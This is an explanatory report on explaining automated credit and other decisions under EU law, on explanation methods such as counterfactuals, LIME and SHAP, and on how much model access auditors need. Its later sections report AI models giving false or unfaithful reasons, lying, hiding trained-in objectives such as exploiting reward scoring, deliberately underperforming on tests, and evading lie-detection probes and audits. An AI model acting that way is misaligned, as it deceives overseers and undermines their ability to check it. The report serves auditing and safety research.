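In the European Union, a customer can demand reasons for an automated refusal. The company has to explain how it used her data to reach the result, however complicated its model is. Researchers have developed several methods for explaining black-box models, but these are designed to answer different questions, and two of them can give different main reasons for the same refusal.

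### What the GDPR gives people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in, give her view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

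Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. It mentions an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, which is part of its introduction and not binding on its own. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi published *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) came to the opposite conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

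The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and showed her a score that suggested very good credit.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give CK. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data about CK behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

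The CJEU chose a different standard, "a genuine right to an explanation", which obliges a company to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because they are not concise and intelligible. The complexity of a model does not excuse the company. For a credit profile, the judges thought it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. They also held that the agency must explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the score it had shown her.

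A company's explanation has to be both brief and accurate. That is hard with a black box because, as Rudin argues, an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases.

A company cannot refuse outright to explain a decision because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out. The authority or court can therefore compare the explanation with the real formula, but only if the customer pursues the dispute to that stage. The CJEU's ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first found that the agency had infringed CK's right to information.

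The GDPR right also applies only if the decision is solely automated. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in a 2023 case about SCHUFA that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan decision may fall outside the rule if the loan officer treats the score as one consideration among several. The consultancy usd expects agreement on amendments to the GDPR in the first half of 2027.

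### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's AI Act includes a second right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help (European Commission, *Article 86*, wording as of 27 July 2026). The European Commission's *Article 13* separately sets out what the maker of a system must tell the organisations that use it.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | AI Act, Article 13 |
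|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company responsible for processing the data | The organisation that uses the system | The maker of the system |
| Who gets the explanation | The person affected | The person affected | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it covers | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rest on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the person thinks they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights | All high-risk systems |
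| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Accuracy, known risks, and what users need to interpret the output |

Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and the other main requirements for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were late. These requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

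The right to an explanation under Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it, and under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, provisions without a date of their own apply from that day. The law firm Steptoe agrees that the Omnibus leaves such dates alone. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then.

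If a system was on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model for years and have to explain its decisions only under the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. BEUC, which represents more than 40 consumer organisations, concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that this excludes cases covered by the GDPR right. Article 86 should matter most when a loan officer or recruiter makes the final decision based on a system's advice.

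BEUC wants the CJEU's reasoning to apply to Article 86 as well. It argues that an explanation must enable people to recognise a breach of the law, such as a lack of effective supervision or a maker's failure to validate the system properly. This is a reasonable reading of a right meant to support complaints, but analysing the model alone could not reveal such failures, because they concern the people who built and used it. Some of this information should be in the instructions that makers must provide under Article 13, but those go to the lender, not the applicant. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a lender may owe an explanation without having received the means to produce one.

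### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose a lender calculates a score from an applicant's income and debts, both in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debts

A hypothetical lender scores applicants by doubling their income and subtracting three times their debts, and it lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10 scores 2 × 40 − 3 × 10 = 50, so the lender refuses her. This formula is short enough to understand without special explanation methods, so it can be used to check the explanations those methods produce.

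A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In this case, an income of 45 would have been enough, since 2 × 45 − 3 × 10 = 60. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their software looks for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's real data x but gives the desired result y′:

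minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, and the first term grows when the result misses the target. The second term, d, measures how much the data have changed. The software raises λ until the result is close enough to the target. The applicant does not have to see the formula, so the method suits companies with trade secrets. It also matches the CJEU's suggestion that people could be told how much different data would have changed the result.

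There is usually more than one counterfactual. The applicant would also have passed with debts of about 6.7, and which change is smaller depends on how d measures distance. Measured in thousands, cutting debt by 3.3 is a smaller change than raising income by 5. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide each change by how much that fact typically varies among people. If incomes typically vary by 10 and debts by 4, the change in income counts as 0.5 and the change in debts as 0.83, so the change in income is now smaller. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, and a lender could give both.

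*LIME*, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the model only for cases similar to the one being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simpler model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. For the lender's score, the simpler model would add 2 points for each extra thousand of income and subtract 3 for each extra thousand of debt.

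LIME's result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose LIME receives only "yes" or "no" instead of the score, and varies income between 38 and 42 and debts between 9 and 11. The best combination scores 2 × 42 − 3 × 9 = 57, so every answer is "no", and LIME would report that neither income nor debts matter. With a wider range, it would report that both matter.

*SHAP* divides the difference between an applicant's score and an average score among the facts about her. Lundberg and Lee presented it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), using a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing the gains of cooperation fairly among players. The share of fact i is

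φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, and S runs over every group of facts that leaves out i. v(S) is the average score when the facts in S are the applicant's own and the rest come from a reference group. The last bracket is the change in that average when fact i is added to S, and the fraction weights each group so that all orders of adding the facts count equally. With 20 facts there are more than a million groups, so for many models the software has to estimate the result from a sample.

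Suppose the reference group consists of customers who got a loan, with an average income of 50 and average debts of 8. Their average score is 76, which is 26 points above the applicant's. Replacing their income with hers lowers the score from 76 to 56, and then replacing their debts lowers it to 50. Reversing the order gives the same changes, so the averages are −20 for income and −6 for debts.

Suppose the lender instead compares her with all applicants, whose average income is 38 and average debts are 6. Their average score is 58.

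| Reference group | Average score | Income | Debts | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debts 8 | 76 | −20 | −6 | 50 |
| Income 38, debts 6 | 58 | +4 | −12 | 50 |

The main reason for the refusal has changed from income to debts, although the lender, the applicant and the model are the same. Each row correctly explains why she scored lower than the reference group in that row. But someone who reads in the second row that her income counted in her favour would probably not guess that earning 5,000 euros more would have got her the loan. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies a reference group, so an explanation based on Shapley values should at least name the one it uses.

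The usual way to explain a model's answer about a picture is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the answer. The simplest kind marks the pixels with the largest gradients, where a slight change in brightness would alter the answer most. On a chest x-ray, the map might highlight a shadow on the lung or the word "portable" in the corner.

### What happened when researchers tested the explanations

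Explanations of this kind can help experts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using photos in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its answers to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the model before they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and three trusted it afterwards. The students could recognise the mistake because they knew that snow is not part of a wolf. An applicant who learns that a lender counted her postcode may not know enough to tell whether that was a mistake.

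A saliency map can look sensible without depending much on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change drastically. Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces sharp outlines, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers.

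A second test used networks that could only memorise their training pictures because the labels had been shuffled. Some methods still produced maps much like those for a properly trained network. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network at all. Viewers may find such a map convincing simply because it shows the outline of the object. A method that fails these tests cannot explain a network's decision, but passing them shows only that the method responds to the weights.

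Different methods also disagree about the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they regard as disagreement, and then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four data sets. The data included COMPAS records and German credit applications as well as news texts and photographs. One of their measures is the share of the most important facts that two explanations have in common:

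feature agreement = number of facts in both top-k lists / k

A stricter measure, sign agreement, counts a shared fact only if it pushes the result in the same direction in both explanations. The two SHAP explanations for the lender have a feature agreement of 0 for the single most important fact and 1 for the top two. But their sign agreement for the top two is only 1/2, because income counts against the applicant in one explanation and for her in the other.

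Krishna and colleagues found that the methods often disagreed, and that data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations often used rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they knew. The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares measure different things. But a customer receives only one explanation and cannot know whether another method would have given her a different main reason. Whoever gives an explanation can also manipulate it.

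*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, proves that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at telling people how the model would respond if a fact changed. For some simple models, people can work out the response from Shapley values. But nobody should treat a Shapley value as advice on what to change without checking it against the model.

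### When a language model gives its own reasons

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, without using any of these methods. The model produces its fluent reply in the same way as any other text, and the reply may not match the computation that led to the answer.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

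Newer models have the same problem. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The explanation was plausible, but it did not describe what the network had done.

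In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) present a way to check a model's explanations without looking inside the model. They altered one aspect of a question at a time, such as a person's identity or a patient's symptom, and measured how much the answers changed. They then compared these effects with what the models' explanations presented as important. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of a person's identity. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

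Language models are also poor at describing what would have changed their decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit an input so that their answer would change. The edits usually changed the answer but were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the edits were typically too small to change the answer. The lender's applicant might similarly be told that she needs an income of 80, which is far more than necessary, or 42, which is too little.

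A company that uses a language model to decide on applications would be unwise to present the model's explanation of a decision as the procedure "actually applied". It can instead rerun the application with a different income and see whether the decision changes. Because language models draw their words at random, it may have to repeat the test several times.

### Understanding, contesting and changing the outcome

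Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell name three purposes for an explanation: helping someone understand a decision, giving her grounds to contest it, and showing her what to change to get a different result. The CJEU's press release on the CK case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions the first two. Neither European right includes advice on how to succeed next time, though many applicants will want that most.

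| Method | Understanding the decision | Contesting it | Changing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Partly: shows changes that would have mattered | Useful against wrong data | The best of these methods, if the person can make the change |
| SHAP | Partly, if the reference group is clear | Points to facts worth checking | Unreliable |
| LIME | Partly, for cases close to this one | Points to facts worth checking | At most a hint about direction |
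| Saliency map | Helps experts find suspicious features in images | Weak without an expert | Little use |
| Language model's own account | Unreliable on its own | A claim to test | Only after running the changed case |

Counterfactuals do best because anyone with access to the model can verify them by entering the changed data. They are especially useful for contesting a decision based on incorrect data. If the applicant knows that she would have passed with debts of 6.7, and her debts are really 5, she can show that she was refused because of the mistake. If they are really 8, correcting the mistake raises her score only to 56, so she would still have been refused. She also needs to see the data the lender used, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to do.

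A counterfactual has limits as advice. It may depend on something the applicant can't change, such as her age, and if she moves to a better-paid job, she may lose points for having just changed employer. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she earns 45,000 euros. A counterfactual about income leaves out the other facts in the model, so it meets the CJEU's standard only if the company also tells her which of her data it used.

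A combination of methods helps applicants understand a decision better than any single method. A lender could list the data it used, give two or three counterfactuals that the applicant could realistically act on, and add Shapley values with a named reference group for applicants who want to know how they compare with others. If the model is a short formula or a points table, the lender can show the actual calculation and doesn't need the approximations.

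Contesting the decision rule is harder than contesting an error in the data. Suppose an applicant suspects that the lender treats women worse than men. The explanation she receives might reveal this if changing her sex alone would have changed the result, but a model can also disadvantage women through facts that correlate with sex, such as part-time work. Detecting this requires comparing the decisions for many applicants, and the GDPR gives her access only to her own.

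## How much do auditors gain from seeing inside a model?

An auditor can compare a lender's decisions on thousands of people, which a single applicant cannot do. This requires only black-box access, which means sending applications to the model and recording the answers. Many developers would rather not allow deeper access, because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call it the minimum that every auditor should get.

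These positions are compatible because a minimum level of access may not be sufficient, and Cen and Alur say it often isn't. The disagreement is over how much access beyond that minimum is worthwhile. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest this depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

### What queries can miss

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible ten-piece prompts. Auditors therefore have to guess which prompts to test. Casper and colleagues consider this guesswork unreliable for finding unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in the input.

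A long run of good answers still tells the auditor something about how often a model fails. If it fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all go well is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%.

An auditor who sees no failure in 3,000 prompts can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In a service that handles ten million prompts a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 failures daily. This estimate also holds only if the test prompts resemble the ones people send, and attackers deliberately send unusual ones.

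Auditors who can only send queries cannot study the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the filter.

Black-box results can also mislead. They depend on which questions the auditor asks, and a developer who knows the questions can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues add that a model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. Queries also reveal little about the cause of a fault. The developer can train the model on the examples that went wrong, but this may leave the cause in place.

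### What weights and documents add

With the weights, auditors can calculate gradients and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. This works best for pictures, because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, while a word has to be swapped for another word. For a language model, the gradient therefore only helps auditors choose which replacements to try. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. The search complements human testing, which finds attacks in ordinary language.

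Outsiders who can't see a model's gradients can sometimes use another model's instead. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people who developed a prompt on an open model and then tried it on the closed ones. An auditor can do the same, but if the attack fails, one developed with the closed model's own gradients might still work.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in its weights, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can make the model answer them. Auditors who fine-tune the model themselves find out what information someone who stole the model, or a customer allowed to fine-tune it, could get.

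Casper and colleagues also hope that inside access could help auditors show that a flaw is absent. If an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear, querying it only lets her collect examples in which it doesn't do so. She would have stronger evidence if no probe could read the user's politics from the model's activations, because the model could not adapt its answers to information it does not have. In practice, this kind of evidence will rarely be available. A capable language model will usually have picked up the user's politics, and a probe may fail to detect them just because it is a bad probe.

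For some questions, auditors need outside-the-box access. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. If documents show that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training, auditors know which biases to look for. Internal test results help them focus on what the developer has not tested. Access to the developer's code saves them time, because setting up fine-tuning properly can take weeks or months.

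### Giving access without losing the model

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. The technical safeguard is de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real model and data.

Deciding which results may leave the server is difficult. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief, but other numbers can reveal the weights. For example, a unit might multiply two inputs by secret weights and add the results. If the inputs 2 and 3 give 0.4, and the inputs 1 and 1 give 0.3, the weights must be 0.5 and −0.2. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and somebody rules on the objection. They say that designing remote access that is both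 secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit is still an open research problem.

Auditors can also work in a secure environment at the developer's offices, which costs more but gives them more freedom. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a precedent, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing would add legal penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other.

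### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design and the finished model. They find that only the finished model provides direct evidence of how a system behaves, because the same data or procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

An example from Facebook shows why auditors benefit from seeing both a system's formula and its output. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts in the News Feed gave reactions, such as the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula early on might have asked the company to justify it, but somebody had to look at the system's output to find out what the formula promoted.

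Black-box audits also have practical advantages. Auditors can use the same test on different models, repeat it after a redesign, and try situations that have not yet come up, without requiring the developer to reveal how the model works. Human recruiters could easily hide their preferences in such a test.

Cen and Alur concede that an auditor cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, which can matter in court. They suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more access the auditor needs. She starts from a presumption, for example that a hiring program does not discriminate, and decides how often she is willing to reject it wrongly. She can then work out what evidence she needs to overturn it. If queries cannot supply that evidence, she has a specific reason to ask for more access. As with the presumption of innocence,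 the burden of proof is on whoever wants to overturn the presumption.

Cen and Alur go too far when they write that a black-box audit is guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a developer may send the auditor answers that the model never gave to those questions.

### Varying access, data and computing power

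Goyal, Cen and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more data and more computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network that they trained for each task. They varied how many of the audited model's layers the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it received and how many weights it had.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap:

fairness gap = | share of group A that gets a "yes" − share of group B that gets a "yes" |

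If a model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 weights. Seeing more of the model's layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

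The gap in approval rates between two groups depends only on the model's answers, and the main difficulty in estimating it is chance. If both rates are near 50%, an estimate from two people per group has a typical error of about 50 percentage points, compared with 10 for 50 people per group. The benefit of a larger probe may partly come from the method, since an auditor who knows the formula can calculate the gap by subtracting one percentage from the other, without a neural network.

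The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the model's decision but looked plausible. They measured success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a manipulated answer gets a higher suspicion score than an honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

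For example, suppose a probe scores three manipulated answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers at 0.6 and 0.2. The manipulated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a manipulated and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

When the probe had access only to the model's yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however much data and computing power it had. A single "yes" from an unfamiliar model could belong to either input. On average, access to the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains traces of it that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

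The simulated developer was dishonest about the answer but handed over the genuine activations for the substitute input. A real developer might falsify the activations too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder. Auditors would avoid this problem by running the model themselves on a secured server, so who operates the model during an audit matters, as well as how much of it the auditor sees.

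### How well probes detect lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each training example contained an instruction to be truthful or to deceive, and a user's question about whether a statement was true. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly about that statement. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

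| What the probe could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped the probe slightly more than thirty times as much data did. Each further layer added an average of 0.01 or less to the score, so for this task an auditor would gain little more from seeing the whole model. The benefit also depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so there was more room for improvement on Mistral.

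When lies are rare, a lie detector with a high AUROC can still wrongly flag many honest replies. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, it finds 90 of them and also flags 4,995 honest replies.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With all the training data and every available layer, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new ones. In one new setting, a model denied knowing something after the user announced a harmful purpose. In another, a model under that kind of pressure chose a different answer from its usual one. On this second kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. When probes had access to hidden layers, training them on more transcripts usually made them slightly worse at detecting new kinds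 of lie.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive in the activations, rather than lying itself. If so, the probes would be least useful against the lies that worry auditors most, those the model tells without being instructed to. The 0.67 figure is a better guide than the 0.99 figure to how well the probes would detect such lies.

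The results for fairness and substituted answers come from tiny classifiers with five inputs, trained on artificial data. The study's contour charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, selected on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than an auditor should expect. A better method, though, might achieve more with the same resources. The probes could read activations but not calculate gradients, fine-tune the model or see its training data, so the experiments do not test much of what Casper and colleagues want access for.

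### Looking for planted flaws

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and test whether auditors can find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known one in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not.

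The game supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team was limited to queries, and that team may have failed through bad luck. The game also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

Querying models worked much better in a medical test. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on the records of a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They planted one flaw in each of 24 copies and mixed these with eight clean models. One kind of flaw understated the risk for a group of patients, so that a true risk of 50% appeared as 27%. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could only ask for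 predictions on invented patients. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models.

It also raised many false or trivial alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real but small irregularities, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something not in the model. A script written for the task found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

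For two clean neural networks, Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights. Astra's descriptions then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' scores, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. The weights probably added so little because these models have only 25 inputs, all with known meanings, and an auditor can vary them systematically, which nobody can do with every possible prompt.

AuditBench tests auditing tools on language models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

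The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many different text openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Two other black-box tools that generated prompts in bulk reached 53.2% and 51.6%. These tools don't need access to the model's weights, but they need more control over the input than a normal chat window gives.

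White-box tools helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They lowered the rate by almost four points on models with the stronger training. One tool changed a model's activations to make it more honest, but this led the model to confess to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

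In one case, a white-box tool found features related to AI governance in the activations of a model biased against AI regulation. The agent identified the bias in 8 of 16 runs with this tool, compared with 1 of 16 without it. But two of the black-box tools led to 15 successes each.

Part of the black-box tools' advantage comes from how the researchers trained the models. A model that learned its behaviour from documents is likely to reveal it when asked to continue a document. On models trained on example conversations, the gains were modest, and with the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The agent often failed to use its tools' information well, so a more capable auditor might gain more from white-box access.

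### When the model gives false reasons

A white-box tool can also look useful simply because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a secret rule that used one to four of ten facts. A third of the models were trained to state their real reasons, a third to state false ones, and a third received no training in giving reasons. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict further decisions.

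| Information besides the ten decisions | Real reasons | No training in reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps internal computations | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

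Asking the model for its reasons worked best when it gave the real ones. False reasons made the auditor's predictions worse, and in those cases only gradient methods helped reliably. Relevance patching helped most when data were scarce. When the auditor had three decisions to work from instead of ten, patching improved predictions by about ten points for models that gave false reasons or had not been trained to give reasons. For the most complicated rules, every method scored only about 57% to 61% on models without that training, not far above guessing.

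These results give auditors a reason to want gradients for models whose explanations they distrust. But the auditor in this experiment could not choose its queries, while Astra could choose which patients to ask about. An auditor who can choose informative queries may need less access to the model's internals.

All these games share the weakness that researchers planted the flaws. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the success of white-box tools depends strongly on how the test model was trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found similarly inconsistent results in medical models with planted biases. Three white-box methods helped auditors find a racial bias, but one of them made an age bias harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to flaws that arise naturally.

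### Which access answers which question

The following table shows the minimum access an auditor needs for a reasonable chance of a useful answer. More access may produce a better answer.

| Audit question | Least access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a lender's model approve one group less often than another? | Black-box, with enough queries | Does not explain the difference |
| Does a medical model with a few dozen inputs misjudge some patients? | Black-box, with a systematic search | Many false or trivial alarms |
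| Did the developer send the model's real answer? | Grey-box, starting with the raw scores | The developer might falsify these too |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Black-box with thousands of labelled replies, or one hidden layer with about a hundred | Works poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
| Does a language model have a tendency that it hides? | Black-box, with control over the raw input | Often fails if the model has had strong training against confessing |
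| Can a determined attacker make the model fail? | Black-box to find some attacks, gradients for a thorough search | Finding no attack does not prove safety |
| Could someone bring back a dangerous ability? | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | The auditor may not fine-tune as well as an attacker would |
| Did the training data contain illegal material or test questions? | Outside-the-box, including the data | Does not show how the finished model behaves |
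| Did the developer take reasonable care? | Outside-the-box, including documents and internal test results | Depends on complete and honest records |

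## Can interpretability methods make large models transparent?

An auditor who has the weights of a large model still needs a way to interpret them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide one by identifying the representations and computations inside a trained network. If they succeeded, people could have transparency without giving up large models. Explanations could also cover how a model computes its outputs, whereas LIME and SHAP only relate those outputs to the model's inputs.

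### What supporters have promised

Brundage and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, collected ways for outsiders to verify what developers claim about their systems. They listed interpretability alongside audit trails and third-party audits, but didn't treat it as a tool that auditors already had. They wanted funding for interpretability research focused on risk assessment and auditing.

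Five years later the promises were more specific. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) writes that Anthropic, the company he heads, aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He would also "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it will be a "sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI". He compares it to an MRI scan and says it should have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, and many other problems.

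The 2027 goal is hard to assess because Amodei does not list the problems or say how many a tool could miss and still count as reliable. The fairest test would be to hide many kinds of flaws in models and count how many the tools find. In the auditing games described above, white-box tools helped with only some models.

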